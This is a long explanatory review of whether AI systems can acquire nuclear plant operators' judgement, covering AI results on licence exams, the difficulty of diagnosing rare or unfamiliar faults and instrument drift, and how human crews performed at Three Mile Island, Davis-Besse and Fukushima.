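A plant may produce years of instrument readings but only a few examples of any particular fault, and even fewer of accidents. Developers can add data from other plants, which helps with shared physics and common equipment but not with one plant's sluggish valve or unusual pipe route.

Hwang and colleagues think they found a similar gap in their exam study. On the 2015 exam for boiling-water reactors, their untrained model scored 48.0%, about four points below its average for that reactor type. Their best trained version scored 68.0%, about 11 points below its own average. They infer that the training questions did not cover some of the exam's topics well. The evidence is weak because one exam has only 50 questions and a margin of error of about 11 points. They also say that a model with such a gap would not be less confident on those topics, but they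 did not measure confidence.

Interviews are most useful for the knowledge that Collins called relational. A veteran can say in one sentence that a valve takes 40 seconds to close, while a model might need many recorded closures to learn the same thing. Earlier learning systems generally needed an engineer to turn such a sentence into data or code. A language model can use the sentence as written, so this kind of knowledge has become much easier to give to a machine.

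### Learning from staff before they retire

Someone still has to get experienced operators to describe how they make their judgements. Olyniec (2026) reports in *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps* that manufacturing plant teams think AI's value depends on capturing knowledge and keeping data secure. A plant owner could interview operators before they leave, or have them talk through recordings of past faults, and store the results where a language model can search them.

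Some projects described as knowledge capture deal with documents. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, concerns "regulatory knowledge capture". Technical specifications are the operating limits and conditions in a plant's licence. Interpreting them may take skill, but they are written down and will remain available after the staff retire.

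The 1988 feedwater study is a better guide to capturing what people know because Roth and Woods focused on one task that often went wrong. A general exit interview would be less likely to produce advice that other operators could use.

Testing new operators on a simulator, with faults from the plant's own history, would be a better way to judge a project that records retiring staff's knowledge than counting the interviews it stores. The owner could give the recorded material to only some of the operators and compare how quickly and accurately the two groups diagnosed the faults. Some of the faults should be ones that the retiring staff never mentioned, to show whether the material helps beyond the cases it describes.

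### Finding a document and making a judgement

Many nuclear AI assistants use retrieval: they search a collection of documents and pass the relevant text to a language model. The documents can be changed without retraining the model. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes RADIANT-LLM, an assistant that takes this general approach, adding to an existing model without changing its weights. The assistant's developer wanted a tool that could keep up with new technology.

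Retrieval helps when someone has written down the answer. In the 1994 feedwater emergency, a perfect search would have found the warning in the background document, but the crew would still have had to decide whether to skip the risky steps.

Access to documents is a separate problem. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, where 14 teams tried commercial models on nuclear research problems. The models were good at summarising literature and planning work, but they gave some wrong technical values and could not produce working inputs for restricted reactor-simulation software. The biggest obstacle was that they could not access or process in-house nuclear data. Newer models may make fewer technical mistakes, but a plant owner would still have to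 give them the data.

### How AI has done on operators' exams

Licence exams let researchers compare models with the standard people must meet. Hwang and colleagues used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a test of reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components that the NRC gave to prospective operators until 2021. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions, and candidates needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up.

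The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation without a network connection. They chose it because many plant owners cannot send plant documents to an outside company. The test covered all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, which contained 697 usable questions. Some versions of the model could search government handbooks, and some had been trained on other questions from the NRC's question bank.

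| Version of the model | Questions correct | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no handbooks | 51.94% | 0 |
| Untrained, with handbooks (best result) | 64.56% | 0 |
| Trained, no handbooks | 75.61% | 4 |
| Trained, with handbooks (best result) | 79.77% | 8 |

Training helped more than access to the handbooks. The best version scored close to the pass mark, but the margin of error ran from 76.6% to 82.6%, so its true level could be above or below the pass mark. Without the handbooks, training raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 78%, but the score on questions with diagrams fell from 71% to 65%. The fall may be due to chance, as there were only 136 questions with diagrams, but a plant owner should check for it because crews use diagrams to trace faults.

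The test was harder for the model than for people in one respect. The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper directly from a public question bank, which candidates could study, but the researchers removed exact matches to the test questions from the model's training data. Close variants remained, but the overall score hardly changed when the researchers left out the questions most likely to have them.

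The result does not show how the best current AI compares with operators. Hwang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which might score higher, and they compared their model with a pass mark, not with candidates' actual scores. The exam also did not cover emergency procedures or plant-specific details. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, a reactor operator must score at least 80% on a 75-question written exam and also pass an operating test.

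Other written tests are further from an operator's job. Roemer, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older model, on 1,064 practice questions about radiation protection in *Artificial intelligence model GPT4 narrowly fails simulated radiological protection exam*. It scored 61.7%, below the pass mark of 67%. In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. The models generally did better on factual yes-or-no questions than on calculations, though guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

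Even a textbook problem can depend on unstated knowledge. One of their sample questions is how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the answer given is 200 kg. But the amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which is not stated in the question. For fuel enriched to 4%, the answer is about 185 kg if the waste contains 0.2% uranium-235, and about 225 kg if it contains 0.3%. A model could calculate correctly and still be marked wrong because it assumed a different figure for the waste.

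### Diagnosis on simulators and test rigs

Diagnosis is a better test of judgement than an exam, but published trials often measure something other than judgement. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) cites an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system cut their errors by 25% and their decision time by 25%. The students had similar backgrounds to new operators, so the result suggests that such a system could help beginners, but it does not show that the system matches an experienced crew.

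*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test rig where the language model GPT-4o advised on start-up. The model correctly flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates. This is useful, but a simple rule can also catch a negative flow rate. It is much harder to notice a reading that is possible but wrong for the circumstances.

The Cognitive Environment Simulation, the older program that diagnosed a coolant leak much as training instructors did, came closer to a direct comparison. But people had written its reasoning by hand, so it does not show that a machine can learn such skill from examples. A fair test of a learned system would give it and licensed crews the same simulated faults and displays, then compare how often each found the cause, how long each took and how often each was confidently wrong.

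### Is any of it beyond a machine in principle?

Most of the obstacles are practical. A project could fail if nobody asked operators the right questions, if sensors were missing or if there were too few examples of failure, but none of these problems makes the knowledge impossible to learn. Nobody can observe the results of actions that were never taken, but this limits operators as much as machines.

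Collective knowledge, which Collins saw no way to make explicit, is the most likely obstacle in principle to AI learning operators' judgement. Language models weaken his case against machines, because they have learned many conventions of ordinary language from text, including conventions that most speakers could not state. A control-room crew leaves a much smaller record of its habits, and those habits change as people come and go. A machine might need to follow the crew's work and conversation for years to learn whose doubts to take seriously. Nobody has shown whether a machine could learn this way.

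Choosing between two safety goals is a different problem. More data could improve estimates of what each choice would lead to, but it could not settle how much of one risk to accept to reduce another. The plant owner and the regulator can decide that in advance or leave it to the crew, as the written guidance did in the 1994 simulator study.

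## Why are rare and subtle plant conditions hard for AI?

An AI model learns from examples, so it tends to be most reliable in conditions similar to those examples. Engineers call a plant state unlike those in the training data an out-of-distribution condition. Crews would value help most in these conditions, which may be rare, like the break of a large pipe, or subtle, like a leak that changes instrument readings by less than they normally fluctuate.

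### Few real accidents to learn from

Serious accidents are so rare that most research on diagnosing them relies on simulators. Researchers had no open data on which to compare their methods, so Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022) published NPPAD, a set of accidents from a simulator of a generic pressurised-water reactor. They describe it in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*.

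High scores on simulated accidents can come from easy tests. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, trained a network to distinguish steady operation from three kinds of accident. The simulations covered 20 sizes of each accident, but every run was at 100% power, and the training and test runs came from the same simulator. The network scored 0.984 out of 1, according to Stefenon and Yow (2026), in *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*. But a pipe can break during start-up, at 30% power, when the normal temperatures and flows are different. Stefenon and Yow report that one common type of network generalises poorly after training at a single power level.

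Other researchers vary the conditions but often mix them before dividing the data into training and test sets. *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions* identifies this as the most common way to test fault diagnosis under varying conditions. The resulting score doesn't show how well a model diagnoses faults under conditions missing from the mixture.

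### What simulators leave out

A simulator reproduces only the physics that its programmers included, and its readings may be less noisy than a real plant's. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* gives the higher noise in real data as a reason to test on both real and simulated data. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey about particle accelerators, adds that a real machine drifts with temperature, radiation damage and settling while its simulator stays the same. These three causes of drift also affect power stations.

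The gap between simulated and real data can be large enough to make training on simulations useless. *FactoryNet* (2026) trained fault detectors on simulated robot arms and tested them on real ones. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.58, even when the simulated and real arms were the same model. *FactoryNet* had not calibrated its simulations, so detectors trained on a plant's own simulator might do much better.

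A model trained on simulations can become much more accurate on real data after training on a few real examples. *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024) describes a model that identifies radioactive materials from their radiation. After training on simulations alone, it was right about 75% of the time on real measurements. Further training on 64 real measurements raised this to about 95%. A plant may have that many records of pump repairs, but not of real accidents.

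Developers can also vary the simulator's settings widely during training so the model depends less on their exact values. This helps only if they vary the setting that later turns out to be wrong.

### Equipment that ages and changes

Even a simulator that matched the plant perfectly on the day of training would go out of date as pumps wore and owners replaced equipment. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, measured the effect of such changes on a real test loop. The loop has the main components of a pressurised-water reactor, with heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Their model used the past minute's readings to forecast temperatures, pressures and flows ten seconds ahead. They trained it on about 2 hours 20 minutes of data covering normal running, a power reduction and a loss of electrical power.

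The researchers then tested the model on two unfamiliar transients. In one, they inserted a heat pipe near the top of the reactor vessel, which gave the heat another way out. In the other, they changed only the schedule of power and flow. The average error was 7.06, compared with 2.91 on the training data. The new conditions may explain only part of the difference, because models usually do better on data they have trained on. Two transients are also a small sample. The model made forecasts rather than diagnoses, but a program that looked for faults by comparing those forecasts with measurements could have mistaken the heat pipe for a fault.

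One remedy is to let the model keep learning. Lim and colleagues tried a system that trained replacements in the background and used one only after it passed fixed checks. This reduced the error to 5.72, still well above the error on the training data. They also warn that learning too readily from live data can amplify sensor faults. Similarly, a model that kept adjusting to a slow leak could come to treat it as normal.

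### When the instrument is at fault

If the reading for the water level in the pressuriser starts to fall, the reactor may be losing coolant or the sensor may be drifting. If the sensor is faulty and the loop that controls make-up water uses it, the loop will add water that the reactor does not need. The true level then rises and other readings change, so the sensor fault has caused a real disturbance. A diagnostic model trained only on data from healthy sensors might attribute the whole pattern to a leak or a faulty pump.

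One defence is to check whether instrument readings agree with each other. Stefenon and Yow inserted readings from simulated faults into data from normal operation, so that some instruments contradicted the rest. Their network, which used the relationships between instruments, scored above 0.96 overall. They acknowledge that the inserted readings do not reproduce gradual drift.

Gradual drift is harder to detect because each reading remains plausible. In *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) added an artificial drift of half a standard deviation, well within normal variation, to simulated readings. Their best detector for simulated accidents flagged only 1.5% of the altered samples, barely above its 0.98% false alarm rate on normal samples. It judged each sample separately, so a detector that followed the trend over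 days might do better.

### Several small failures at once

A plant with 200 components that can each fail in one way has 200 possible single failures, 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. To cover every case, developers would have to simulate each combination at several power levels and with the failures in different orders, which is more than they can run. Combined failures do occur. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open after the plant lost its main feedwater.

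One failure can also hide another. Crews in the 1994 simulator study had to find a leaking relief valve while cooling the plant, and an AI model in their place would receive the same overlapping signals. A model built to give one answer per event could name only one of two simultaneous faults, even if it had learned to recognise each separately.

### Faults that are not on the list

Many diagnostic models are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of faults. As Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) explain in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, a classifier trained on faults A, B and C will answer A, B or C even when the plant has fault D. It also tends to do so with great confidence, because of the way it calculates probabilities. The network gives each fault a score, here a, b and c, and converts the scores like this:

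P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so if fault D produces scores of 6, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the classifier reports fault A with a probability of 98%. That figure means only that the readings look more like A than like B or C. A crew could easily conclude that A is almost certain and start the wrong procedure.

The classifier needs a way to answer that a fault is not on its list. Kim and colleagues tested a method called OpenMax, which records the typical pattern of scores for each listed fault and how far correctly classified examples usually lie from it. When a new case is unusually far from all the patterns, OpenMax moves probability from the listed faults to an extra answer, "untrained".

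Researchers used a simulator at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute to produce three kinds of accident: a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture and a break in a main steam line. They trained networks on two kinds and then tested whether the networks would recognise the third as unfamiliar. Every network perfectly classified the kinds of accident it had been trained on. With OpenMax, the networks also recognised every coolant loss and tube rupture as unfamiliar when that kind had been left out of training.

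For the steam-line break, however, one network recognised the accident as unfamiliar in 99% of cases, another in 89% and another in only 38%. The networks differed only in their activation function, a detail of their internal arithmetic. All of them scored perfectly on familiar accidents, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which one would fail.

These results are also optimistic, because Kim and colleagues reported the best result from a range of OpenMax settings and needed data on the withheld accident to know which setting was best. They acknowledge that developers would generally have no data on an unexpected event, and suggest choosing the setting by withholding a known accident instead. That works only if the unexpected event is similar enough to the known accident.

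### Measuring how unfamiliar a condition is

Aseeri (2026) ran a stricter test in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*. Aseeri trained a network on NPPAD data from four families of accident: coolant loss, tube rupture, steam-line break and feedwater-line break. The network was right on about 95% of new runs from these families. Aseeri withheld every other kind of event from training, and five of these had enough runs for a meaningful test.

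The network converts each five-minute stretch of readings into a point, and training places points from the same kind of accident close together. A new point far from all the training points is probably unfamiliar, so the distance serves as a score. To decide how far is too far, Aseeri set aside 142 runs of familiar accidents and put their scores in order. In general, with m such runs and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

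k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 142 runs and an error rate of 5%, k is 136, so the method would reject any run that scored higher than the 136th. Aseeri also made the threshold stricter by adding a safety margin. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the chance of rejecting a familiar accident by mistake stays below the chosen rate. The guarantee holds only if future accidents resemble the runs used to set the threshold. Aseeri warns that ageing equipment, drifting sensors or operators' actions could break that condition. The method does not guarantee that it will catch an unfamiliar accident.

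With the error rate set at 5%, the method wrongly rejected 3.8% of familiar accidents and caught 83% of unfamiliar ones. It caught almost every case of four kinds, usually within five minutes. But it caught only 9% of moderator dilutions, in which the boric acid in the coolant slowly becomes weaker and the reactor's power tends to rise. Because operators also dilute the acid on purpose, the early signs of an unwanted dilution can look like routine work. When Aseeri withheld steam-line breaks from the training as well, the method caught only 36% of these accidents, which had also caused trouble for Kim and colleagues.

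The 83% may overstate the method's performance, because Aseeri chose this way of scoring after comparing it with others on the same withheld accidents. A rule that combined several scores caught only 57%. The method also needs many familiar runs. The safety margin raised the number needed for a 1% error rate to about 222. With only 142, the method could not set a usable threshold, so it rejected nothing.

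It is easier to detect that something is wrong than to recognise a new kind of accident. Ohemeng and Sheldon also used NPPAD, but their detector learned only from normal running. For each sample x, it calculated

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the normal readings and Σ describes how they vary together. The result, d, measures how far a sample is from normal, and it can be large when no single reading is extreme but the combination is unusual. The detector flagged 96.6% of accident samples, including every sample of moderator dilution, which Aseeri's method nearly always missed. It did worst on load rejection (a sudden loss of electrical demand), at 71%, which Aseeri's method caught almost every time. Using both might therefore catch more than using either alone.

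However, the normal data consisted of 302 samples taken ten seconds apart, or about 50 minutes of steady running on a simulator. A real plant also goes through start-ups, tests, load changes and seasons, and many of these would look abnormal compared with those 50 minutes. With so few samples, the false-alarm rate of 0.98% represents at most three false alarms.

Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several networks and checking whether they agree, or by repeating a calculation with parts of one network switched off at random. Aseeri tested the second method, and it separated familiar from unfamiliar accidents less well than distance did. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

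### Checking the readings against physics

Physical laws still hold in a condition that nobody has simulated. If pumps add 5.0 kg of water a second to a reactor's coolant system, 4.9 kg a second leaves through the normal outlet, and the amount in the system stays constant, then 0.1 kg a second must be leaving some other way. A program can report this without an earlier example of the leak.

Measurement error limits what such a check can find. If each flow meter is accurate to about 1%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.07 kg a second, so the gap of 0.1 could easily come from the meters. Averaging over an hour reduces random noise but does not correct a badly calibrated meter. Aseeri proposes adding balances of mass, energy and reactivity (a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking) to catch slow dilutions, but has not tested the idea.

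Detailed physics codes can take over when a learned model abstains, but they are slow. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) used 11,000 simulations of one kind of accident at one plant design to train and test a fast network that imitates a severe-accident code. On scenarios held back for testing, the network's forecasts failed badly in about 4% of cases, fitting worse than a constant average would have.

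The researchers screened out these failures by accepting only forecasts that stayed close to the training data and sending the rest to the physics code. None of the accepted forecasts failed, but the check accepted only 37% of scenarios. The researchers had deliberately set a strict limit. An analyst working in advance can wait for the slower code, but a crew in an emergency would get little help from a tool that gave no forecast 63% of the time.

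### One real warning among hundreds of false ones

Subtle conditions cause trouble even for an accurate monitor. Suppose that a monitor checks a plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks. It will raise about 526 false alarms a year. Suppose also that there is one real precursor in the year (an early sign of a serious fault), and that the monitor has a 95% chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are true is then

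0.95 / (0.95 + 525.6) = 0.18%

or about 1 in 550. The crew would get an alarm about every 17 hours, which they could find time to investigate. But they would have good reason to expect each one to be false, and they might check the real one less carefully.

The owner could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more weak signals. The owner could instead require persistence, so that the alarm sounds only after several positive checks in a row, or require a second signal, such as a radiation reading to confirm a fall in pressure. The table assumes that the precursor lasts just long enough to meet each rule once, and that the second signal has the same error rates as the first.

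| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the precursor | Share of alarms that are true | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive check | 526 | 95% | 0.2% | None |
| Two in a row, if false alarms occur independently | 0.5 | 90% | 63% | 1 minute |
| Two in a row, if half of false alarms continue to the next check | 263 | 90% | 0.3% | 1 minute |
| Ten in a row, if half of false alarms continue each time | 1 | 60% | 37% | 9 minutes |
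| Two independent signals at once | 0.5 | 90% | 63% | Until the slower signal responds |
| Two signals, if 1% of the first signal's false alarms also affect the second | 6 | 90% | 14% | Until the slower signal responds |

Waiting to see whether an alarm persists works very well if false alarms are independent of each other, but often they are not. A drifting sensor or an unusual load can keep triggering the monitor for hours, so waiting a few minutes achieves little. A second signal can help with a bad sensor if the two signals do not share a power supply, a calibration error or a model.

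The delay matters little for a worn bearing that will take weeks to fail, but it could matter a lot for a growing leak. If a precursor lasts longer than assumed in the table, the monitor has more chances to detect it, which is another reason to use persistence for slow faults.

### Drifts that are too slow for one shift to notice

Supporters of AI reply that people also miss weak signals, and that a computer can monitor thousands of them without getting tired. This is a good argument when the changes are slow. Suppose a reading fluctuates by 1% from minute to minute and drifts by 0.1% a week. During a 12-hour shift it drifts by less than 0.01%, which nobody could see. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging a day's 1,440 readings reduces them to about 0.03%, and the drift becomes visible in a week or two.

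Stefenon and Yow describe a case from a real nuclear plant, in which Zhang and colleagues applied a neural network to data from the circulating water system, which cools the plant's condenser. The data came from several sources and were not labelled with known faults. The network was more sensitive than traditional measures and allowed earlier diagnosis. But Zhang and colleagues compared it with other calculations, so the result does not show that the network found something the plant's staff had missed.

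A plant owner could test a monitor by running it on old records from before known equipment failures. The test would compare the monitor's first alarm with the first time staff reported a problem, and count the false alarms in between. The count matters because watching more signals produces more false alarms. A thousand monitors like the one in the example would together raise about one false alarm a minute. Alerts about slow drifts could go to maintenance engineers, who have days to investigate them, instead of to the control room.

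## How well have human operators done when plants behaved unexpectedly?

Human crews, like AI models, have few real accidents to learn from. People who want operators to keep control argue that a crew can still work out what is happening in a situation nobody rehearsed. Investigators have reconstructed several nuclear emergencies almost minute by minute, which makes it possible to test that argument. Two of the four emergencies described here ended with melted fuel, and in the other two the staff kept the reactors safe after important equipment failed.

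### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when Unit 2 lost the main supply of feedwater to its steam generators. With less heat leaving the reactor, the coolant pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

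The control room lamp for this valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed. They missed other signs of the leak, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

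Emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, while the water level in the pressuriser rose. A high level there normally means that the reactor has plenty of coolant. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam was forming elsewhere in the system. Both sent water up into the pressuriser while the reactor as a whole was losing water.

The operators feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no steam to cushion changes in pressure. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core came out of the water, overheated and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

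The crew had more than two hours to find the leak, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. The leak stopped after a newly arrived supervisor had the block valve closed. The control room made the diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that even before that day, the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

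The case complicates the argument from tacit knowledge because the operators' practised sense of what the pressuriser level meant misled them. Their intuition did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trust, because the crew had never had feedback that could correct it. Their training simulator could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure. Engineers and managers who came to help also had trouble understanding what was happening.

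Some investigators called operator error the fundamental cause of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this was a full explanation and also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly designed control room. Better training would probably have made the most difference, because a crew that understood how the water level in the pressurizer could rise during a leak would have had reason to doubt the light suggesting that the relief valve was closed.

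### Davis-Besse, 1985

Six years later, a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all feedwater and then restored it. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. At 1.35 a.m. on June 9, 1985, it was running at 90% power when one of the two main feedwater pumps tripped. The reactor shut down 30 seconds later. A false signal then closed the valves in the main steam lines, which cut off the steam that drove the other pump.

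The auxiliary feedwater system should have started automatically when the water in the steam generators fell to a set level. An operator tried to start it just before then, as he had been trained to do. The buttons were in two columns of five, at knee height on a panel behind the main console. He pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low water level. The control logic responded as if both steam lines had broken, and closed the valves that would have let the water in.

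He had very little to gain by acting early. The timeline in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) shows that the automatic logic responded to the low level in one steam generator four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and detected the low level in the other generator five seconds after he pressed them.

The shift supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute. But the valves failed to reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had tripped because their turbines ran too fast. By 1.44 a.m. the crew had tried everything they could from the control room.

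Four equipment operators went to locked rooms in the plant, some of them running. Two of them got the stuck valves open in about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor prepared a start-up pump, which had an electric motor and so needed no steam. He had to open four valves and fit fuses, at four different places. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the job, but he finished in about four minutes.

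The two operators at the auxiliary pumps had more trouble. They turned the handwheels on the steam valves and thought the valves were open, but they had only taken up the slack. One was afraid of damaging the equipment and did not push hard enough. A more experienced colleague then arrived and opened the valves with a wrench. Crews took turns testing these pumps each month, but with steam at 235 pounds per square inch, compared with about 900 that night. The investigators estimated that the lack of hands-on practice caused a delay of about five minutes.

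The start-up pump delivered water at about 1.51 a.m., and both auxiliary pumps followed within four minutes. The steam generators had been without feedwater for about 12 minutes. Analyses that the investigators reviewed suggested the crew had roughly 30 minutes to an hour to act before the accident would have become much more serious.

This is the best evidence of tacit skill in the four cases. It is hard to put into words how much force a stiff valve will take, even if it is easy to write down "use a wrench". The skill was also narrow. The owner had trained and certified the two operators who struggled, but neither had done this job before, and the monthly test would not have shown them how the valve felt at full pressure.

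The crew's judgement in the control room is harder to assess. With both steam generators dry, the emergency procedure required the crew to cool the reactor by injecting water directly and releasing coolant into the containment building. One operator suggested this twice. The shift supervisor waited because he expected the feedwater to return at any moment. He later called the procedure "a pretty drastic step", since it would have shut the plant for days of cleaning.

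He also had poor instruments for the decision. The procedure counted a steam generator as dry when its level fell below 8 inches, but the gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches. Both channels of the display that should have shown the trends were out of order. The delay did no harm because the feedwater came back quickly. If the colleague with the wrench had arrived much later, the same decision might have led to core damage.

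The relief valve on the pressuriser also stuck open for a time, as it had at Three Mile Island. The operator wrongly concluded from the pressuriser level that the valve had closed. He did not check the acoustic monitor that the plant had added after the earlier accident, which was on another panel about seven feet away. But he followed good practice and closed the block valve as a precaution, which protected the plant despite his mistake. By the time he reopened the block valve, the relief valve had closed.

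The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the operators at Davis-Besse made several serious mistakes but worked well together. It blamed the event mainly on the owner's poor care of the equipment, which malfunctioned 12 times in about half an hour. It also concluded that step-by-step procedures are not practical for events outside the plant's design, where the outcome depends on whether operators understand the equipment. The Davis-Besse operators were able to recover the plant because they had that understanding and enough time to act before the core was in danger.

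### Fukushima Daini, 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the east coast of Japan caused all four reactors at Fukushima Daini to shut down automatically. The first tsunami reached the plant 36 minutes later. Flooding disabled the seawater pumps that carried decay heat away from three of the reactors, but one off-site power line still worked, so the control rooms still had lighting and most of their instruments.

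Steam-driven pumps could keep water in the reactors for a while, but heat was building up in the containment. The staff inspected the flooded buildings, found out which equipment could still run and ordered replacement motors. About 200 people then laid some 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect the pumps to working power supplies. They restored cooling to all three reactors on March 14.

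No procedure described this job. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a review by the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), singled out the work at Daini for praise. That work is strong evidence that people can solve a problem nobody has prepared them for. It is weaker evidence of tacit judgement, because much of what the staff needed was ordinary engineering knowledge, such as which power supply could carry which motor's load. They also had days, whereas the crew at Davis-Besse had minutes.

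Fukushima Daiichi, about 10 kilometres away and with the same owner, had a much worse outcome. But the tsunami also did much more damage there, so the comparison does not show that its staff had poorer judgement. The wave was 14 to 15 metres high and cut all alternating-current power at five of the plant's six reactors. Three of those five, including Unit 1, also lost the direct-current power that supplied many of the instruments.

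### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam from the reactor rises into the tubes and condenses, and the water flows back by gravity. The condenser therefore needs no pump, but it works only if the valves in its pipes are open. After the earthquake, the operators opened and closed one of these valves several times to stop the reactor from cooling too fast. The valve was closed when the tsunami arrived.

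The crew then lost the indicators that showed whether the condenser was running. The loss of power also caused the logic that protects against a broken condenser pipe to send signals to close the valves, as if a pipe had broken. With the condenser barely working, if at all, the water in the reactor was boiling away.

Nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. When it runs at full capacity, the water in its tank boils and sends out a loud jet of steam. Staff who looked for steam that afternoon saw some, and the plant's managers in the emergency centre still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor. In the evening, some indicators came back and showed closed valves. The operators opened them, saw steam briefly, and closed one again because they feared the tank was empty. An inspection seven months later found that the tank was still about two-thirds full.

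Some people in the control room had doubts. *Fukushima plant chief admitted mishandling of reactor cooling system*, a press report based on testimony the Asahi Shimbun obtained, describes a worker who suspected that evening that the condenser was failing and asked the plant's chief, Masao Yoshida, to arrange for more water. Yoshida later told a government committee that he regretted making a wrong assumption.

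The government investigation's chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that teams in the emergency centre passed important information to their section chiefs, who announced it to the others. This is a reasonable way to manage a large emergency, but a report that expressed doubt could easily seem less important each time someone passed it on.

After the accident, a Japanese safety organisation calculated that Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started running within an hour of the tsunami. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, responded to press coverage of this analysis (TEPCO, 2011). The calculation shows how much depended on the condenser, but not that a crew without power or working indicators could have started it in time. INPO warned against using hindsight to argue that different actions would have prevented the whole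 disaster.

Here the operators lacked knowledge that comes from experience. Someone who had often heard the condenser running might have realised much sooner that it was not running. This supports the claim that such knowledge matters, but also shows that operators will not always have it when they need it. The owner could have given the crew some of that experience by running the condenser in regular tests.

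### How often do crews fail?

Safety analysts use human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how often crews fail, which four well-known cases cannot show. HRA gives the probability that a crew will make an error in a particular task. Analysts combine these probabilities with equipment failure rates to estimate the risk of an accident.

One of the best-known sources is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which they wrote for the NRC. It gives these basic figures for the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event some time after the alarms:

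| Time since the alarms | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to almost certain |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 300 |

The ranges are wide because the figures come mainly from expert judgement. The figures also describe fairly ordinary conditions. The crew at Three Mile Island missed the leak for more than two hours, and the table would put the chance of failing for that long below 1 in 10,000.

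Analysts adjust the figures for worse conditions. SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005, starts with an error probability P₀ of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. It then multiplies together factors for problems such as stress or poor training. When there are three or more such problems, it converts the combined factor M into a probability with

P = (P₀ × M) / (P₀ × (M − 1) + 1)

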